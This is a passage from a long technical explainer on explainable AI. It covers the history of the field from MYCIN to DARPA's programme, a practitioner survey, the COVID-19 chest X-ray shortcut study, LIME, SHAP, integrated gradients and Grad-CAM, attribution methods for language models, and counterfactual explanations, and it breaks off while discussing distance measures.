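# Explainable and Interpretable AI: Its Goals, Its Methods, and the Gap Between Explaining a Model and Correcting It

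## What explainable AI is and what it promises

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Most of its work concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind medical image analysis, speech recognition and chatbots. Researchers either build models simple enough for a person to read, or leave a complicated model as it is and build a second tool that describes its behaviour. XAI is meant to help engineers find faults sooner, users know when to rely on a system and when to overrule it, and people challenge decisions about themselves. Researchers have often postponed the separate question of whether an understandable account of a model also helps anyone fix it.

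### Why a network is opaque when every number is visible

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on until the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting millions of them in whatever direction lowers the error on a set of examples.

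Anyone with a model's file can print every weight, but the file doesn't record what the numbers mean. DenseNet-121, a network design popular for reading chest X-rays, reduces each image to 1,024 numbers and computes its final scores as weighted sums of them. A reader can see that one of these numbers counted heavily for a given patient but not what it represents, which might be a shadow in the lung, the tilt of the shoulders or a letter in the corner of the film. Tracing the number back through the earlier layers leads only to more sums. The pixels are no easier to interpret, since the same pixel can show a rib in one film and empty background in the next.

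Researchers call such a model a black box because people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see its code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model can therefore be public and still be a black box. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, and *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 1.2 billion times by April 2025, yet understanding of how such models work lags far behind their use. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are opaque to their own developers from models that are opaque to experts in the subject or to the public.

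### Terms, and where usage conflicts

For most purposes in this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general, in terms the intended reader can follow. This is only a working definition. In *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what counts as an explanation.

Interpretability commonly means how well a person can follow a model's own workings, while explainability means how well someone can give an understandable account of its outputs, by any method. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and Afroogh and colleagues have even found "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations" in print. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for tools that describe finished models and "interpretable" for models that people can read. Under that scheme,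 mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which parts of a finished network carry out which steps, belongs to XAI despite its name.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. An interpretable model needs no such procedure because its decision rule is simple enough for a person to read directly. An example is a points table that adds two points for age over sixty and three for high blood pressure.

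Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the heat map for one patient's X-ray, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs. Ten sensible heat maps do not establish that the eleventh patient will get a sensible diagnosis, though people easily draw global conclusions from local explanations.

The difference between faithfulness and plausibility matters most for what follows. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or find convincing. Suppose a heat map highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray. A radiologist will find it plausible, but it is faithful only if the network based its score on the lungs. A map that highlights a letter at the edge of the film looks absurd, but it may be faithful, because the network may have based its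 score on that letter.

Afroogh and colleagues define an XAI explanation as a second model whose faithfulness to the first is lacking or unknown. They reason that a perfectly faithful model would leave no black box to explain. This definition excludes, before any testing, explanations that are known to be faithful. Faithfulness comes in degrees and experimenters can test for it, so it makes more sense to leave the question open until there is evidence.

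### From rule traces to language models

People wanted explanations from AI systems before today's opaque models existed. In the early 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections using several hundred hand-written rules. One rule said that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, its explanations began when Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule to help debug the system, and the team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

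*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a consultation with the finished version of MYCIN. The program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead. MYCIN then displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. MYCIN lists the first three conditions as already established. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW displays the grounds for any fact on the list, and for one of them the only ground is that the doctor entered it earlier.

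These traces were necessarily faithful, because the program printed the rules it was running. They also gave experts a way to correct the program. In 1973 Anthony Gorry of MIT had written that a medical program must identify the steps of its deduction so that an expert can correct them, and MYCIN's developers adopted this idea. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* notes that they used rules partly because rules are easy to modify. An expert who disliked a rule could rewrite it and so change how the program behaved. But the traces did not explain why a rule was medically true.

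Neural networks broke this link between reading a system and repairing it, because they had no rules to print. By the 1990s they were beating symbolic systems on many tasks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the many attempts to extract rules from trained networks, and warned that without some capacity for explanation the networks might never reach their full potential. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a method that doesn't use the inside of the network. It feeds the network real and artificial cases, records the answers, and grows a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) that imitates them, adding each new question where the expected gain in agreement with the network is largest.

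With at most fifteen questions, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test patients in a heart-disease dataset and 85.7% of cases in a DNA task. The heart-disease tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data and 84.5% for the network. These results are good, but the tree still misdescribed the network for about one heart patient in seventeen and one DNA sequence in seven. The tree is also separate from the network, so removing a bad branch doesn't change how the network classifies cases.

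Van Lent and colleagues first used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It caught on after DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme under that name. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at a briefing for bidders in August 2016, proposed that roughly eight to twelve teams, with $800,000 to $2 million a year each, develop explainable systems from 2017 to 2021. The teams could modify deep networks to learn explainable features, build more structured models, or infer a readable model from a black box, as TREPAN had done. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, by Gunning and Aha, summarises the aim as creating systems that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust.

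Gunning's briefing lists six questions that users ask about opaque systems, ending with "How do I correct an error?" Beside them, he lists six things that users of an explainable system will be able to say, ending with "I know why you erred." This last statement promises that users will understand an error, but not that they will know how to correct it. Elsewhere in the slides, he marks conveying how to correct mistakes with "(perhaps)", and he lists correctability under "Extra Credit" in the evaluation plan.

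Even diagnosis proved hard in DARPA's programme. Reviewing their own work on it in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) reported that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often cling to them. Afroogh and colleagues credit DARPA with making post-hoc methods mainstream, while interpretable models, one of the three strategies in the original plan, became an afterthought.

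The field then had to deal with large language models, which are networks that learn to write from huge amounts of text. A language model can explain its answer in words when asked, which a heat map cannot do, but it is far too large to read, and nobody knows how to build an interpretable one. Many researchers therefore turned from scoring inputs to studying a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They also began checking whether the reasons a language model writes down are the ones that drove its output.

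### Who wants explanations, and for what

MYCIN's developers gave five reasons for explaining a system's reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Debugging and persuasion are in tension, because a programmer debugs to find the system's errors, while persuasion succeeds if the doctor agrees, even when the system is wrong. Later writers have added other goals, and it helps to distinguish them because different people have them.

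Developers want to debug the model, so they need a faithful account of where it goes wrong, in as much technical detail as they can use, even if a layperson could not follow the account.

Doctors, analysts and drone operators usually can't change the model, but they have to decide, case by case, whether to rely on its output. In one of DARPA's test tasks, an analyst received recommendations from a system that searched large amounts of video and text, and had to pick out the false alarms. A good explanation raises these users' trust in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones. The goal is warranted trust, which exists because the system is trustworthy and would fall if it were not. An explanation that makes users more confident in every answer, right or wrong, fails at this goal even if they like it.

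When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant usually doesn't see the model behind the decision. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know which facts counted against the application, whether they were correct, and what would have changed the result.

Scientists sometimes care less about the model than about the patterns it has found. Craven and Shavlik hoped that a readable decision tree would reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. But even a faithful explanation only describes how the model works, so if the network has picked up a quirk of the dataset, a scientist may mistake that quirk for a fact about the world.

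Finally, companies and regulators want explanations for legal compliance. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation made this a concern well beyond Europe, though what the law requires is a separate question.

### What people in the field report doing

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Their main results cover 34 people, about 71% of them academics, so the results reflect research more than industry. The most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust, at 58.8% each, followed by debugging at 52.9%. Only three of the 34 mentioned compliance. The trust option was worded as "enhancing" trust, which is different from matching trust to the system's reliability.

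Feature attribution was the most common method: 24 of the 34 respondents had used it, across sixteen techniques. About 29% had used concept-based explanations, 26% counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the output), 24% explanations from a language model, and 12% mechanistic interpretability. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research backed it (29%).

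Of the 34 survey respondents, fifteen (44.1%) reported that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had judged correctness by comparing explanations with expert knowledge. That comparison mainly tests plausibility, and it fails in the cases that matter for debugging, because the true explanation of a model that relies on something foolish will disagree with the experts. Another five had run no check and assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even so, about three quarters of respondents thought the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, and people who cannot check an explanation cannot easily tell whether it helped.

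These figures exclude nine respondents who had used only interpretable models. All nine reported moderate or significant help, but three did not know how to check the quality of explanations. The group is too small to compare with the other respondents.

Moshkovitz and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness in some way, and 11% included a study with human users. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic (31%), followed by mechanistic interpretability (19%) and feature attribution (18%). From one year's meeting to the next, the share of papers on mechanistic interpretability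 rose from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Researchers are thus moving away from the methods that most of the 34 respondents used.

The machine reading is rough. It agreed with human readers on 88% of the 25 answers checked by hand, so a figure like 11% could be off by several points. It also records only what papers claim. By its count, half the papers claimed to be mainly about interpretable-by-construction models. That share is surprising for a field so focused on the inner workings of black boxes, and loose use of "interpretable" may partly explain it. The scarcity of user studies is a more robust finding because it barely varied among the conferences, although papers at two conferences in the neighbouring fields of vision and language included such studies nearly twice as often. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should settle its definitions and tests before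 it produces more methods.

### A chest X-ray classifier, from fault to verified correction

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, has become a standard example of a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. It also separates four steps that people often treat as one.

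The first is noticing that something is wrong. The training data combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A second set of images was enough to expose the problem, without any explanation method. Researchers can even find such a fault in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained only to detect one kind of shortcut. They showed that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical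 professionals.

DeGrave and colleagues then computed saliency maps to explain the fault. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw healthy X-rays so that they would pass for COVID-19 cases. This network clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed the letters.

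They tested whether these explanations were faithful by editing the images, a more direct check than most explanations in the field have had. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, a roughly millionfold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. They compared this with swapping a thousand random patches of the same size in each image. None of those swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as far, and only about four raised the odds for the negative image further.

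At this point the team knew that the model was faulty and largely why. But finding and explaining the fault had not changed the model, and a hospital that installed it the next day would have received the same wrong diagnoses.

Correcting a model means changing the model, its training data or its training to remove a fault while keeping the rest of its behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues recommended collecting and processing images the way future users will, and training the network to predict something closer to the medical question, such as how much visible disease the lungs show. They did not carry out either correction. Their other experiments suggest that knowing the shortcut is not enough to fix it. Networks trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region still did well on images from that region and badly on images from elsewhere, and simpler models did no better.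 Painting over the letters in the images would not stop a network from relying on the shoulders as a cue. A common technique that forces a network to ignore an image's source cannot work here because source and diagnosis coincide, so the network would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

The last step is to verify the correction, and good results at a new hospital are weaker evidence than they seem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, about as well in unfamiliar hospitals as in familiar ones. A classifier that used those cues as shortcuts could therefore pass an outside test and still have the fault. To verify a repair of the marker problem, one would have to swap the markers again, confirm that the score no longer changes, and do the same for the shoulders. One would also have to compare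 the old and new models patient by patient to find cases that the old model handled well and the corrected one handles badly.

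## How feature attribution explains a finished model

DeGrave and colleagues noticed the letters on the X-rays by using feature attribution. This method works on a finished model and leaves it unchanged. Its supporters think a model can be as complicated as its task requires, as long as people can get an explanation of each output afterwards.

### The case for explaining afterwards

The main attraction of explaining a finished model is that its accuracy doesn't suffer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that many of the best classifiers are not readable, so an explanation method should work on any model as it is. Altering a model to make it explainable can reduce its accuracy. Class activation mapping, an early way of making heat maps for images, required engineers to replace the last layers of an image classifier and train it again. Selvaraju, Cogswell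 and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared a standard network with a version rebuilt in this way. The original's top guess was wrong for 30.4% of images, and the rebuilt network's for 33.4%. Their own method draws maps from the original network, so the error rate doesn't change. This comparison covers only one network and one technique, and researchers dispute whether readable models are less accurate in general.

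A method that needs only inputs and outputs also works on any model. A bank can apply it to purchased software whose inner workings it cannot inspect, use it to compare two different kinds of model, and keep using it after replacing one of them.

Attribution is also a quick way to check for shortcuts. A model that relies on a quirk of its training data can still do well on new data from the same source, as the COVID-19 networks did. But someone who knows the subject may see that something is wrong just by glancing at the highest-scoring words or regions.

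### LIME: a simple model around one input

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to one input, as a winding road looks straight over a few metres.

Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive. LIME first divides the review into parts that a person can understand, such as words (for a photograph, it would use patches of similar, adjoining pixels). It then makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies closer to the original get more weight, according to the formula exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula, with one number per word, that predicts the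 classifier's scores for the weighted copies. The user limits the number of words in the formula, for example to ten. A large positive number means that the word pushed the rating up.

In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the classifier and *G* is the set of simple models LIME can select from. *L* measures how badly a simple model *g* approximates the classifier on the copies, with each copy weighted by its closeness *π*, and *Ω* penalizes complexity. LIME selects the *g* with the lowest sum of *L* and *Ω*.

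Computing a LIME explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 randomly altered copies of the input, and around ten minutes for a large image network of the time. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty comes from the randomness of the copies, so two runs on the same review can give different numbers.

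Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a long-standing benchmark. The classifier was right about 94% of the messages held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. With the headers removed, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

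Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected for each class. It was right only 57.3% of the time, little better than chance. They also trained a version without many of the suspect words. It did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. LIME revealed the shortcut, but the improvement came from editing the data and retraining, and the new version still got nearly a third of the web pages wrong.

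The same paper is better known for a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That example is weaker evidence because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 hand-picked photographs. Attribution has also found shortcuts that nobody planted. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark that organisers and entrants had overlooked for many years.

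However, the quick check can only reveal a shortcut that corresponds to one of the scored parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Removing patches one by one cannot show that the colour of the whole picture matters. The sharpness and contrast that indicated the diagnosis in one collection of COVID-19 X-rays are shortcuts of the same kind. LIME can also fail when the model is far from linear even close to the input, although measuring how well LIME's formula fits the copies can give some warning.

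### Shapley values: dividing the credit

LIME's numbers depend on a weighting that its designers chose by judgement, and the numbers need not add up to the model's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a more principled way to divide credit among the features in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which economists developed to share the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

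An invented loan model looks at two features of an applicant, high income and low debt. The approval score is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with high income only, 0.3 with low debt only and 0.9 with both. Feature attribution divides the gain of 0.7 from having both features between them. One way to do this is to add the features one at a time and credit each with the change in score, but the credit depends on the order. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

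| Order | Credit to high income | Credit to low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.45 and debt gets 0.25, and together they make up the full 0.70. For any number of features *n*, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

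*N* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in the set *S* are present. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half, as in the table.

Building on a 1985 result in game theory, Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the values and the starting score add up to the model's output, which here is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays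 the same whatever other features are present, that feature's value does not fall.

Giving each feature only one number hides interactions between features. In the loan model, income alone adds 0.3, low debt alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.3. The Shapley calculation splits this bonus equally between the two features, giving values of 0.45 for income and 0.25 for low debt. A model that scores 0.2 with neither feature, 0.65 with income alone, 0.45 with low debt alone and 0.9 with both has no bonus, yet it gives the same Shapley values. An applicant who reads "low debt: 0.25" might expect to lose 0.25 by running up debt, but in the original model the loss would be 0.40.

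Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to calculate, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations, and 30 features have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced Kernel SHAP, which, much like LIME, removes features in various combinations, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. Instead of weights chosen by judgement, as in LIME, Kernel SHAP uses the only weighting that makes the fitted numbers Shapley values, which gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the features.

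### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can use calculus instead of testing thousands of altered copies of an input. The gradient of a score gives a slope for each input value, which is how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. For an image, one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope for every pixel. A gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its slope.

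Slopes can mislead when a model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example. A network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero, although it is the only reason the output isn't 0. The same can happen to a network that is already certain of its diagnosis, because small changes to the decisive pixels no longer affect the output.

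Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by adding up slopes along a path. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, blends the baseline gradually into the real input and measures the slopes along the way. The score of feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

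*F* is the model's output, *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all input). The integral is the average slope along the path, and the bracketed term in front of it is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the input the correct score of 1.

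The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the user can add steps if the scores don't add up to that difference. A translation network needed between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Integrated gradients also have a uniqueness proof. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) recounts that any path from baseline to input gives scores with most of the desired properties, but only the straight line is guaranteed to treat interchangeable features alike. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 and 0. The first number is always the smaller along the straight path, so integrated gradients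 give it all the credit. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values to their input values. They concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective". Each proof shows only that one method uniquely meets its own list of requirements, which doesn't settle what "contributed" should mean. Experiments are still needed to test whether a given map is faithful.

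Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, works on regions instead of pixels. A late layer in an image network produces a stack of small grids, often 14 by 14 cells, each recording where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM calculates the slope of the chosen label's score with respect to every cell and averages the slopes over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse, but computing it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map also depends on the label, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat.

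Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on a classifier they had trained on image-search pictures to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added pictures of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the classifier, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. As in the newsgroups example, the maps helped identify what to change, but the correction came from retraining on new data. Some researchers instead train a model directly to have better attributions, which is a form of correction, not just explanation.

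### The choices behind a score

A finished heat map or bar chart doesn't show the choices that went into it, though each one changes what the scores measure. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nine of the 34 respondents named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty.

A baseline is what the user compares the output with. The loan example compared the applicant with someone who had neither advantage. A loan officer could instead compare the applicant with someone who has a high income and high debt, and who therefore scores 0.5. These two people differ only in debt, so debt accounts for all of the 0.40 difference in their scores. Both explanations are correct because each explains the difference from its own baseline.

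For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a score near zero from the network, such as a black image or random noise. The formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline, any black pixel in the image gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on its darkness. This is a problem for chest X-rays, in which healthy lungs look dark. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines, and chose X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as the baselines. Their maps therefore explain why one patient's score differs from the average score of those patients. The maps looked similar when they used X-rays from other hospitals as baselines, which makes their findings more secure. However, *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on which baseline is best.

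LIME's users also choose a neighbourhood, and in the loan model this choice changes the attributions. If LIME gives equal weight to all four combinations of the two features, the best linear formula gives income 0.45 and debt 0.25. These match the Shapley values, although the formula predicts a score of 0.825 for the applicant instead of 0.9. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the applicant with neither feature gets less and less weight, and the numbers approach 0.60 and 0.40. The applicant's score would fall by these amounts if the applicant lost one advantage and kept the other. They add up to 1.00, more than the rise of 0.70, because each includes the full bonus for having both. LIME therefore estimates a feature's average effect when the neighbourhood is wide, and the effect of a slight change in this applicant's situation when it is narrow.

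The most important choice may be how to fill in absent features. In the example, the model could score an applicant "without" income, but a real model needs a number in every field. Lundberg and Lee define the score as an average over the people who share the applicant's known features. Because this is hard to compute, they usually draw the missing values from everyone in the data or insert each feature's average value instead.

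The definition and the simplification can give opposite answers. Suppose a model uses income but not postcode, and wealthy applicants live in certain postcodes. Under the definition, postcode gets some of the credit because knowing it changes the expected score. Under the simplification, which draws missing values from everyone, postcode gets none. An auditor should use the simplification to find out whether the model uses postcodes, and the definition to find out whether postcodes predict people's scores. But drawing from everyone creates impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data contained no such cases, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the model's outputs for unrealistic mixtures distort the attribution scores.

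### How far attribution carries over to language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no single score to divide up. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended writing. The usual workaround is to hold the model's response fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it when parts of the prompt are missing. This explains the exact wording of the response, so the same advice in other words counts as a different output.

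Long texts are another obstacle. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP requires a lot of computation on them. They also contain many words that matter only in combination. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to find these combinations in *ProxySPEX*. Their method hides random sets of words, runs the model on each version, and trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the results. It then reads the most important words and combinations from the trees. The method needs relatively few runs because important combinations tend to contain smaller combinations that are also important.

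Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on altered inputs about 20% better than a formula with one number per feature. Two of the datasets used versions of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Under the rule Butler and colleagues used to set the number of runs, explaining one output for a 256-word text takes about 4,000 to 16,000 runs. They also cite evidence that SHAP values predict outputs on altered inputs less accurately than guessing the average does. This comparison is somewhat unfair because SHAP divides the full text's score among its words and was never meant to predict scores for texts with half the words missing. But it does show that users can't add up SHAP values to work out what the model would do with a shorter prompt.

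Gradient-style methods need much less computation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model twice on the same fixed response, once with the full prompt and once with chosen prompt tokens replaced by a marker that normally ends a text. It then traces the difference in the response's log-probability back to individual tokens in one backward pass. At each step of the computation, it uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point, so the token scores add up exactly to the difference. A positive score means that a token supported the response, and a negative score means that it counted against it. Where two quantities change together, the method mostly splits their joint effect equally, so the scores, much like Shapley values, don't show which effects came from combinations. The choice of baseline also remains a problem, since a prompt full of end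 markers is a strange input to compare with.

DeltaTrace took about 11 seconds in total to explain 16 responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Liang and colleagues hid facts in long texts, asked the model to retrieve some of them, and checked how many of the relevant tokens were among the 10% that each method scored highest. With two facts to retrieve, DeltaTrace found 67% of the relevant tokens, compared with 46% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. With eight facts, DeltaTrace found 14% and FlashTrace 8%. The fixed 10% limit makes the task harder as the number of facts grows, but a user who looked only at the top-scoring tokens in the eight-fact test would still have missed most of the evidence. DeltaTrace also needs the model's weights, so people who can access a model only through an interface can't use it.

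Feature attribution is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a model reads a contract, writes "the notice period is 30 days" and then answers "30 days". If the written reasoning is held fixed, hiding the contract barely changes the probability of the answer, because the model can copy it from the reasoning. Attribution then credits the reasoning for information that came from the contract. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that read both images and text, therefore follows the influence of the input through the intermediate steps as well as directly. Liang and colleagues score the reasoning and the answer together, so the contract's effect on the reasoning is counted too. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to long conversations with AI agents, tracing an answer to earlier turns and those turns to still earlier ones.

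*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each written step affects later steps, using only ordinary runs of the model. It explicitly does not examine how one step leads to another inside the network. Its scores can show that a conclusion depends on the third sentence of the reasoning, for example, but not what the network computed when it processed that sentence.

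## Telling people what would change a decision

A feature-attribution score can show a rejected loan applicant that debt counted against the application, but not how much debt to repay to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that people affected by a decision need to know what would have changed it, not how the model works. In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have to differ for the model to give a different output.

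Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Few laypeople could use a description of millions of weights, and companies resist publishing their models for fear of losing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system. A counterfactual avoids both problems. Anyone who can run the model can also check it easily, by entering the altered application and seeing whether the answer changes. But a counterfactual is true only of the model, which may be wrong about the world. In the paper's example, someone trusts a person only because that person is a Capricorn, which explains the trust but doesn't justify it.

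### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues reverse the usual training procedure, holding the weights fixed and adjusting one person's data until the output changes. They look for the altered input *x′* that solves

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

*x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model with its weights *w*, and *y′* is the target output. The squared term measures how far the model's output for *x′* is from the target, and *d* measures how far *x′* is from the real data. *λ* sets how much missing the target matters compared with making a large change. In practice, a computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising *λ* each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

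The result depends heavily on how *d* measures distance, because a pound of income and a year of age have no common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

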